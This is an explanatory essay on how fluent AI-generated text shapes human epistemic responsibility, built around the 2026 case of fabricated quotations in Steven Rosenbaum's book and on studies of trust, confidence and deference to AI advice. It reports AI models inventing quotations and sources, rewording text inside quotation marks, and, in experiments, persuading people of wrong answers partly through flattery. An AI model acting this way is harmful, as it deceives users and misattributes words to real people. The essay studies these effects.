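# How fluent AI text affects human agency and responsibility for knowing

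## What does it mean to be responsible for knowing something?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. People use products that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, summarise documents, draft letters and reword their own writing. The text is usually fluent, meaning easy to read and understand, and it is just as fluent when it is false. False or invented content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

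Philosophers have long asked what a person owes to others when forming a belief or passing one on. Psychologists study what people feel they owe, and whom they blame when a claim turns out wrong. Both groups can now also study the many claims that are AI-mediated. A claim is AI-mediated when a person or organisation makes or accepts it after a language model supplied or reworded it. Some writers in both fields argue that relying on such text changes how people see themselves as knowers, authors and agents. A well-documented case from 2026 illustrates their worry.

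### The Future of Truth

Steven Rosenbaum, a documentary filmmaker and media entrepreneur who runs the nonprofit Sustainable Media Center in New York, released *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* on 12 May 2026, with a foreword by the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. He had started the book about four years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and first researched it with Google, academic papers and books. He later also used ChatGPT and Claude, which he disclosed in the acknowledgments. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum's (2026) account in Fortune, describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, during which editors and proofreaders challenged citations. About 30 people worked on the book, according to *Steven Rosenbaum*, Jordan Harbinger's (2026) notes to a podcast interview with him.

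On Sunday 17 May, five days after publication, Benjamin Mullin of the New York Times phoned to ask for the source of one quotation, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. By Monday night Rosenbaum had conceded that the book contained "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", and on Tuesday the Times put the story on its front page. *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the version syndicated in the Miami Herald, reports more than half a dozen bad quotations in just the sections the Times had reviewed.

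The quotations in Rosenbaum's book were wrong in different ways. The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the lines attributed to her, which compare an AI model to a mirror. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* do not appear in it and are also wrong about psychology. Meredith Broussard of New York University did say the sentence attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science at Boston University, recognised only the first half of his quotation. He said the ideas agreed with his work, and he thought the wording would be acceptable without the quotation marks. But a quotation is a claim that someone used particular words, so it can be false even if that person agrees with the idea.

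Organisers cancelled events, and a podcast dropped an interview it had already recorded. Rosenbaum eventually said 26 quotations did not hold up (Harbinger's notes, from November, list about 20). He paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition.

In his October account, he also explains how the errors got through. The early hallucinations were easy to catch: web addresses that led nowhere, false document identifiers, and quotations with no source. Later ones were harder to spot. He writes that during 15 months of editing, the AI "fixed" some quotations because "it felt it knew better". He and his editors caught the obvious errors but missed some that read cleanly. He adds that he should have caught them: "That was my responsibility, and I own it."

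Within a few lines, Rosenbaum describes a program as having opinions about prose and takes the blame himself. These are consistent, because what put the words on the page is a separate question from who should have stopped them. Still, I would not rely much on the word "fixed".

It implies a judgment and a genuine original quotation, which fits McIntyre's half-true sentence but not Barrett's, since her book held no original to fix. A simpler possibility is that Rosenbaum used the software to refine his language, as he says he did, and that it also reworded text inside quotation marks.

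### How a language model writes

Language models naturally produce fluent errors because of how they compose text. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of human writing, adjusting it until it predicts well how that writing continues. They then train it further, on example answers and with rewards for better ones, so that it replies usefully to requests. Many products also let the model search the web, consult a database or run other software, and add the results to the text it continues from.

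Nothing in that loop by itself separates a true sentence from a false one. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) formally describe true and false continuations as draws from the same probability distribution. On their account, the output matches the facts only where probable wording happens to coincide with them, or where something outside the model, such as a retrieved document, constrains it. Quotations are awkward because a sentence about AI on the kind of topic Swisher covers, with her name attached, can be highly probable whether or not she ever said it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published a similar story from the author of a forthcoming book called *The Truth Illusion*. Google's Gemini summarised the book so well that he thought it had understood the essence, and nothing in that summary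 warned him that it would then invent quotations from media appearances to promote the book.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and hold that language models form no beliefs at all, and that larger models become more fluent without coming any closer to knowing. This claim is stronger than needed to explain why the errors look right, and other researchers dispute it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that isolated failures are weak evidence that a model lacks some cognitive capacity, since people also make predictable mistakes, including false memories that psychologists can induce in the laboratory. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) also complicates the claim, because it found large gaps between a leading model's internal estimates of confidence and the assertiveness of its wording. Models have changed a great deal since then, but if that finding was right,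 the model had some information about its own uncertainty that its wording did not convey to the reader.

### Causing, writing, vouching, answering

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and a sentence, and in Rosenbaum's case they come apart.

A person can help cause a text to exist without writing it, since writing means choosing the words. The software caused the Swisher quotation to exist, Rosenbaum's use of the software was an earlier cause, and the editors who let the quotation pass helped cause its appearance in print. Rosenbaum insists that he wrote the book and AI did not, which can be true of the book as a whole even if it is false of a given sentence. His descriptions of where AI's role ended also vary a little. In May he told the Times that he had used the tools in "research, writing and editing", whereas the October account mentions organising research,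 summarising documents and refining language. According to *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing*, from Miller's Book Review, a critic named Oremus thought he recognised a chatbot's mannerisms in the prose.

Rosenbaum writes in his MediaPost column *I'm Out Of Exile* (2026) that he has come to doubt people learn very much from asking "Did you use AI to write this?" This view is convenient for him, but it is right at least about the quotations, since Broussard's sentence was entirely her own and the citation was still false.

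Readers relied on Rosenbaum's vouching. To vouch for a claim is to present it as your own, so that others may ask you to defend it. An author vouches for a whole book by putting his name on it, and Mullin's phone call asked Rosenbaum to defend what he had vouched for. He was still responsible for doing so despite the disclosure in the acknowledgments. Readers could learn from it that AI had played a part somewhere, but not which sentences to doubt, and Rosenbaum himself said that it did not excuse the errors.

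A person may also feel that they must explain and defend a text, which is a psychological matter we can call felt answerability. Rosenbaum's statements suggest that he has it. But a public apology made to a newspaper is not very good evidence of anyone's state of mind, and we can infer little from it about what he felt in the months when the quotations entered the text.

Accountability is the duty to explain a claim and bear the consequences if it is wrong. A society or an institution assigns this duty from outside. The Times asked the author for the explanation, and the event organisers made the author bear some of the consequences. BenBella Books, whose imprint published the book, did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, and the distributor, Simon and Schuster, declined to comment.

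Where a court can enforce that duty, it becomes liability. For example, courts have punished lawyers who filed citations that a model invented. The cancelled events and the dropped podcast interview were not liability in this sense, because no court imposed them.

Observers also form views about who is responsible. An attribution is a judgment, correct or not, about who caused or wrote something, or who deserves the credit or blame for it. Any false AI-mediated claim therefore raises four questions: what the person feels responsible for, what observers hold them responsible for, what the law or a profession assigns to them, and what they are in fact responsible for. Surveys and experiments can answer the first two questions, but they cannot settle the last, which takes an argument about what people owe one another.

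### Due care and blame

That argument usually starts with epistemic agency, a person's control over forming, checking and revising their own beliefs. It comes in degrees. Rosenbaum had a lot of control over what he believed about Barrett's quotations, since he could have opened her book and checked them. Someone leafing through *The Future of Truth* in a shop had less, and could reasonably trust that the quotations were accurate.

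Epistemic responsibility means having a duty to take due care before forming a belief or passing it on, and being open to criticism afterwards for failing to do so. Carelessness and criticism usually go together, but luck can separate them. Many quotations in Rosenbaum's book are accurate. If he took any of those from a chatbot without looking them up, he was as careless about them as about the false ones, but nobody questioned him about them. A writer can also be wrong without being at fault, for example if she checks a quotation against a forged transcript and prints it in good faith. She owes readers a correction, but they have no grounds to blame her.

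Rosenbaum argues that the old standards of proofreading and fact-checking could not cope with software that replaces facts with believable fictions, and five rounds of editing do not look like negligence. But he had some warning, because by his own account the hallucinations he caught early on, while he was still writing the book, included quotations with no source. That gave him a reason to check every quotation the software had touched.

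Finding the source and seeing whether the words are there is an old check, and Harbinger's notes recommend it to listeners too. It would have exposed both of Barrett's quotations. So the old standard seems to have been good enough to catch these errors, but nobody applied it. Rosenbaum concluded that he should have caught them, and that looks right. It is harder to say how much of the blame his editors or the companies that sell the software share.

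### The erosion thesis

One author's lapse does not establish a trend, and people invented quotations before computers existed. The larger worry is that routine use of fluent AI text wears down the habits and attitudes that epistemic responsibility depends on. This erosion thesis combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The first concerns ignorance. A person who does not know something can notice this and suspend judgment. According to the thesis, people who have a fluent answer monitor their own ignorance less, so they accept or repeat the answer before asking themselves whether they know. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for a related condition, in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation.

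People who let a model draft or reword their text may feel less like its authors, and therefore less bound to explain and defend it. Their accountability can remain unchanged even as they feel less answerable. Writers can also feel like a text's authors and still miss its errors. Rosenbaum was certain that he had written his book, but it still went to print with the false quotations.

A third claim is that people attribute responsibility differently when they know that AI was used in the work. They might shift part of the blame for an error onto the software, or blame the person more for having used it. They might also withhold praise for a good result but blame the person for a bad one as much as they would have without AI. Rosenbaum's remarks about the "fixed" quotations suggest that even one person's attributions can be mixed.

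*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. Capraro argues that people ordinarily treat one another as agents because human beings can respond to reasons, recognise obligations, anticipate consequences and answer for what they do. He hypothesises that if people come to describe a person's action as output generated from earlier inputs, they may ask less about intention, negligence and commitment, and see less for anyone to answer for. Rosenbaum credited a program with feelings and a sense of knowing better, whereas Capraro worries that people will stop describing themselves in such terms.

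## Why does fluent text make a question feel settled?

The erosion thesis starts with someone who accepts an answer before asking whether they know it. Fluent wording could encourage this by making text easier to read, which makes it seem truer, or by suggesting a knowledgeable speaker. A chatbot also gives one finished answer, with no other documents beside it to compare. There is some evidence for each explanation, and the oldest concerns ease of reading.

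### Easy reading and judged truth

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". On the usual account, a reader who knows little else about a statement treats the ease of processing it as a sign that it is true, without asking where that ease came from. It may come from her knowledge of the subject, which is relevant to whether the statement is true, or merely from a legible typeface.

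Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the clearer statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance would predict.

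The effect was small (about 0.13 standard deviations), and later work has weakened the case for it. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that varied colour contrast, sometimes switching suddenly from low to high. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

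Repetition has much better support. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the larger effects that small studies tend to report. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it may also strengthen the links in memory between the things the statement mentions. Both could contribute to the effect, so these studies do not show how much of it comes from ease of processing alone.

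Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, tried to separate ease of understanding from ease of seeing. They gave 264 people trivia statements in high or low contrast. Some statements were paraphrases of ones shown earlier in the session, so the content was familiar but the wording was not. Familiar content had more influence than contrast on whether people judged a statement true, while contrast had more influence on how attractive they found it. In the published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer of the 2026 meta-analysis makes a fair objection to such comparisons. Researchers cannot conclude that one kind of ease matters more unless they first check that repetition and contrast make reading easier by the same amount.

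A chatbot's answer is easy to process mainly because it is easy to understand, so the repetition studies are probably the closer comparison. But those studies mostly used single statements that participants could not judge from their own knowledge. They support the idea that ease influences belief when people have little other basis for judging a claim, but they don't show how much clarity adds to the credibility of a four-paragraph answer.

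### A speaker behind the words

Readers also draw conclusions about whoever produced a text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces a long tradition of treating language as evidence of a mind. Descartes thought that a machine might utter certain words in response to certain stimuli, but that only a being with reason could arrange words to suit endlessly varied circumstances. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed comparing machines with people through typed conversation. For a long time, whether language is evidence of a mind mattered little in practice, because no machine could keep up such a conversation.

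When a person asks a question and gets a coherent reply that fits it, she may assume that something understood the question, because until recently nearly every such reply came from somebody who had. She may then assume that it also knows the answer. This last step in the inference is the weakest, since even people who understand a question perfectly can be wrong about the answer.

People have made this inference on much weaker evidence. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in humanlike wording, much as people see a face in a cloud. They think that knowing you are talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. They also caution that not every attribution of mental capacities to an AI system is mistaken. Their paper is a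 review and does not measure how much the impression of a mind adds to anyone's belief in a particular claim.

Readers discount fluent text to some extent when they know AI produced it, though the evidence for this is indirect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed identical answers to 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults, and varied whether the answers appeared as AI output or as traditional search results. People trusted the same text less when they thought AI had produced it.

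In conversation, though, people seem to prefer AI advice to human advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants trusted advice from an AI 83% of the time and advice from a human 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, so the AI may simply have argued better.

### One finished answer

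A search engine returns a list of documents. The user chooses which to read, and if two of them disagree, she can see that the question isn't settled. A chatbot returns a summary that may leave out the disagreement. She then has an answer and no obvious next thing to read. She can still check the answer, but checking is now an extra task rather than part of finding it.

Many people see AI-written summaries without opening a chatbot. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 Google searches across seven countries, 56% of general-knowledge queries and 51% of health queries returned an AI-written answer.

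*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people did online research with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, but the search engine users appeared to engage with the material in more depth. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* argues that conventional search takes students longer but also makes them compare sources. It describes a middle way in which students draft an answer with AI and then verify it with a search engine.

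In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) took 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections of conversations, each with the user's next message. They kept the cases in which the user had replied to something checkable. In these cases, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it 28.7% of the time, and otherwise carried on.

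The recorded rate of checking was more than a quarter, so users were not entirely passive. The true rate could be higher, because the transcripts do not include what users looked up elsewhere. The saved records may also lack some links that users saw at the time.

Adding links would not necessarily solve the problem. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links increased people's trust in AI answers just as much when the links were invented as when they were valid. Many participants apparently assumed that if a source was given, someone had already checked it.

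### Changing the words around an answer

Wording, length and accuracy usually vary together, so to test style most cleanly, researchers can keep the answer fixed and change the words around it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested style this way with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia, with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Their main task was to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

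The researchers also measured the model's confidence, which the readers never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their default style. Readers of the multiple-choice answers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Readers scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities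 contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers.

For the second experiment, the researchers produced nine versions of the explanations. In each, the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine.

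Readers' confidence closely followed the confidence stated in the answers. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data fitted "no difference" between those scores about four times as well as a difference.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a more honest style by keeping only the ratings where the model's stated confidence matched its internal confidence. In that subset, readers judged the answers' reliability better. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most readers lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

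The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to better performance would look overconfident on such a set. This may explain some of the overconfidence, but it cannot explain why extra words raised confidence when the answer stayed the same. Longer explanations also offer more apparent reasons, however, so the result reflects persuasive detail at least as much as ease of reading.

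*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested the effects of passing a text through a long chain of AI rewriting. Participants read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive, in either the original or the rewritten version. For both texts, they rated the rewritten version 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible on a seven-point scale. The rewriting had less effect on what they intended to do. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Steyvers and colleagues, because the rewriting tended to make hedged claims more assertive, which changed their meaning as well as their wording.

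A softly worded reply can also contain the right information and still leave the reader with the wrong belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a randomised study in which crowdworkers read AI responses to false statements. Some responses corrected the statement explicitly, some did so indirectly, some affirmed part of it before correcting it indirectly, and some only affirmed it. Most of the forms of correction did not reliably convey that the statement was false.

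Some signals of uncertainty work better than others. Readers in the Steyvers experiments responded sensibly to "I am not sure", but when Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer to show the AI's confidence, people trusted the answer less, whether the colours marked high or low confidence. Perhaps any highlighting reminds people that the text might be wrong.

Jones and colleagues compared a conversation with a one-line message. In their third experiment, 420 undergraduates answered two-option questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then received advice on five of them. On the fifth, the AI always favored the wrong option after the student had chosen the right one, with 95% confidence on average. A one-line message naming the wrong option persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation of up to five minutes persuaded 42%.

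The difference of 25 percentage points is large, but fluent wording may not explain all of it, because the AI could also give reasons, answer objections and flatter the student. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. Accuracy also mattered. In the second experiment, the first conversation was about a question on which the student tended to hold a confident view. When the AI disagreed with the student, it won 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. This advantage disappeared on the questions about which students were least sure. People seem to evaluate an argument when they know something about its subject, but they often use chatbots to ask about unfamiliar subjects.

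### The epistemia argument

Quattrociocchi and colleagues combine these concerns into a larger argument. Search engines and recommendation systems filter existing documents and leave the judging to the user, whereas language models generate new text, merging searching, selecting and explaining into one response. The researchers then compare how people and models arrive at a judgment, and find a difference at each of seven stages.

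| Stage | A person | A language model, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | starts from perception and social contact | starts from text |
| Parsing | makes sense of a situation | splits a string into tokens |
| Experience | draws on memories and learned concepts | draws on statistical associations |
| Motivation | has emotions, goals and values | has no aims of its own |
| Causality | reasons about causes and alternatives | relies on correlations in text |
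| Metacognition | notices doubt and can suspend judgment | cannot monitor doubt and must produce an output |
| Value | commits to a judgment that has consequences for them | predicts words and has nothing at stake |

People usually treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, and language models produce both without any of the processes in the middle column. The result is epistemia, the feeling of knowing without having done the work of judging. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. Automation bias presupposes a source that could in principle deserve trust, and they deny that a language model is one. They also hold that epistemia persists when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

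The weakest part of this argument is its account of how models work. They write that models "lack metacognition entirely", but the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Defenders can reply that a probability is not the same as noticing one's own doubt, and that the models' default wording did not express that probability. This is a reasonable point about self-awareness, but it still means the models had information about which answers were likely to be right. Even if a model must always produce an output, that output can be a refusal or an admission of uncertainty, and Biswas and Lin tracked both in ordinary conversations.

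The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, after the epistemia paper appeared, are even harder to reconcile with its account. Some had been open problems for decades, so the training text contained no finished proof for a model to imitate. A program that checks proofs is one of the outside constraints that Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow for, but it can only reject bad proofs, not find good ones. A process guided only by what sounds plausible would almost never find a correct proof for a hard problem.

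At least in mathematics, generating text can be part of finding out what is true. This doesn't show that language models hold beliefs, or that they are as reliable about what Kara Swisher once said, which no proof checker can verify.

The claim about users could still be right even if the account of the machine is wrong, because none of the mechanisms above depends on what happens inside the model. In the Steyvers experiments, longer explanations made readers more confident even though the models' internal confidence was informative.

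If we set aside its account of how language models work, however, epistemia becomes a more familiar problem. A patient who takes a doctor's word, or a student who reads an encyclopedia entry, also gets a conclusion without doing the work behind it. If a language model can be a reliable source, we have to ask whether people trust it to the right degree, as we would for any other source. Someone might still think that people lose something valuable when they stop judging for themselves, even if the answers are correct. But that is a claim about what is worth preserving, so we can't test it by measuring how often the model is wrong.

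The experiments so far support only part of the claim about users. They measured trust, agreement and confidence in an answer, which are not quite the same as a feeling of knowing. Experiments that give people an AI answer and ask whether they know come closer to measuring that feeling. Plausible wording seems to make evaluation easier to skip rather than replace it entirely, since users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges that Biswas and Lin examined.

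### When fluency is a fair cue

Trusting fluent text can also be sensible. People who understand a subject usually explain it more clearly than people who do not, so clarity is some evidence of truth. The anonymous reviewer in the *Peer Review File* makes this point against the assumption that relying on ease is always a mistake. Text is often easy to read because it is coherent or agrees with what the reader already knows. The error is to treat ease as evidence of truth when it comes from something incidental, such as a clear font.

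Bayes' rule gives the condition exactly:

odds that a fluent claim is true = odds that any claim from the source is true × P(fluent | true) / P(fluent | false)

Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If its true claims are twice as likely to be fluent as its false ones, the odds that a fluent claim is true rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If its true and false claims are equally likely to be fluent, the probability stays at 80%. In that case, the reader may still be right to accept the claim, but her reason is the source's record, not the claim's fluency.

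For chatbots, the ratio is probably close to 1. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared the relevance of models' answers with their correctness. Every model scored well on relevance, from 0.73 to 0.82, but the correlation between relevance and correctness across individual answers was only 0.08. Relevance is not quite the same as fluency, but both make an answer look competent to someone who does not know the law.

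This partly excuses the students who changed their minds in the Jones experiments. In the second experiment they got about half of the questions right on their own, and they had probably used AI products that would have done better. Deferring to the assistant was therefore a reasonable policy. It failed because the experimenters had told the assistant to argue for wrong answers.

People can learn to interpret fluency differently, which makes its influence less worrying when a source turns out to be bad. Vogel and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Christian Unkelbach in which participants first learned that high-contrast statements tended to be false. They then judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones, the reverse of the usual effect.

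But this kind of learning needs feedback. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them on the final question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the reliable adviser persuaded 38% and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

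Outside a laboratory, the correct answer often arrives late, as it did for Rosenbaum, or not at all.

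## Do people with an AI answer at hand still ask whether they know?

According to the erosion thesis, people say "I don't know" less often when they have a fluent answer available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Two of the three researchers helped develop the idea of epistemia, so they had a stake in the result, but the team registered its plans in advance for four of the experiments.

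The researchers asked all participants the same six questions about small visual details in films. One was about the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, an Italian animated film, and another was about the vehicle Monica drives in the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text would probably answer incorrectly. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

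### Saying "I don't know"

In Study 1a, 314 people were asked the questions, and one group could put any question to the model first. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it.

The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people. This time, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three stored replies the model had given earlier to that question, chosen at random. In this version, Study 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with access.

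The stored replies were short and specific. For the question of which animal decorates the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the three replies were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. None matched the answers the researchers accepted, which were a sea monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird. The crocodile reply included the explanation that the animal suited the film's Egyptian setting. Anyone who had seen two of these replies would have known that at least one was wrong, but each person saw only one.

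Two of the researchers sorted the responses by hand. They counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining to answer, but counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. The measure therefore misses some doubt, because a participant who repeated the AI's suggestion with a question mark was counted the same as one who was sure.

### When a wrong answer costs money

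A wrong guess carried no penalty in these first two experiments. In half of the conditions in the next three, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 repeated these terms before every question. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared beside each question whether participants wanted it or not, much as AI summaries appear above search results.

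| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

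In every comparison, people with AI declined to answer far less often and got fewer answers right. Unsolicited advice had about the same effect as advice people had asked for. This is less surprising given that people who could choose asked for advice on more than five of the six questions when no money was at stake.

The low scores with AI mostly result from the study's design. Only two of the 18 stored replies would have counted as correct (a white football kit and a green turtle), so someone who copied every reply would have got about 11% right. The comparison with people who had no AI is more informative. They got about 27% right, and because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, those with AI would presumably have done about as well by themselves. Some of them must therefore have got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

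Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, participants with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 questions on average, compared with 5.3 for the others, and they got the answer right more often. But they were still much too willing to answer. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the Study 2 figures, someone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing, while the average participant would have lost about 7 cents without AI and about 38 cents with it.

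Marcoccia and colleagues expected people to decline more often when mistakes cost money, but expected AI to weaken this effect. The predicted interaction did not appear in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, for example, money raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Percentage points may understate how much money mattered to people with AI, because their rate of declining started near zero. In Study 3, that rate more than quadrupled when money was at stake, while the rate without AI rose by a little over a quarter. Study 4 shows a similar pattern, but Study 2, which mentioned the money only once, does not. In relative terms, two of the three experiments went against the prediction. Even so, people with both AI and money at stake declined much less often than people with neither.

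### A lower threshold or a higher estimate?

After each question in Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Declined questions can explain only a little of the difference in confidence. People who decline a question presumably report low confidence in their "answer", which would lower the average for the group without AI. But even if everyone who declined had given a rating of zero, the people who did answer would have averaged about 36.

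Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for responding, so they need to know less before they answer. I think a simpler account fits the data at least as well. Suppose a woman answers whenever she thinks she is probably right. Without AI, she puts her chances at 30% and declines. With AI, she puts them at 76% and answers. Her threshold is the same, but she is now relying on bad evidence. On this account, she did ask herself whether she knew enough to answer, and concluded that she did because the AI had given her an answer.

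The two accounts make different predictions about people who are equally confident. If the threshold has moved, people with AI should decline to answer less often than people without it who feel just as sure. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report that comparison or identify the mechanism. People may trust the AI, find it easier to commit to an answer when one is already there, or fail to notice their own doubt because the text reads smoothly.

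Even here, confidence in an answer differs somewhat from a feeling of knowing. Someone who has just read a bus number off the front of the bus can be sure of it without thinking she already knew it.

Marcoccia and colleagues find the amount of deference striking because people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards what an adviser recommends. But experiments on advice typically ask participants for their own estimate first, and someone who has never heard of *Like a Cat on a Highway* has none to adjust.

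### Surrender and offloading

People who add up a restaurant bill on a calculator leave the arithmetic to it, but they still decide what to add and may notice if the total looks absurd. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means giving a limited task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint dated 11 January 2026, Shaw and Nave contrast it with what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for herself.

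Many psychologists distinguish fast intuition, or System 1, from slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that happens outside the brain, in software. In offloading, a person still deliberates, using what the software supplies, whereas in surrender the person hardly starts to deliberate. The same chatbot reply could lead to either, depending on what the person does with it.

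Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

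In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, and those who had the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. People without it solved 45.8%. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 (the abstract gives 15). Those who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

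Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Part of the increase was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall and the others 46%, but confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse, with or without help, but they still did much better with right advice than with wrong advice.

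Some people resisted bad advice better than others. Across the three experiments, those who said they trusted AI more were much more affected by whether its advice was right. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test, were somewhat less affected. Trust was the most consistent predictor, and in the second experiment it was the only one of the three traits that reliably predicted whether people followed the advice they had read. About a third of the participants in that experiment used the chatbot once or never. They trusted AI less than the others but scored no higher on the reasoning test.

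It is harder to say how much of this was surrender. Shaw and Nave looked at the trials in which people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender (73% of these trials), and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

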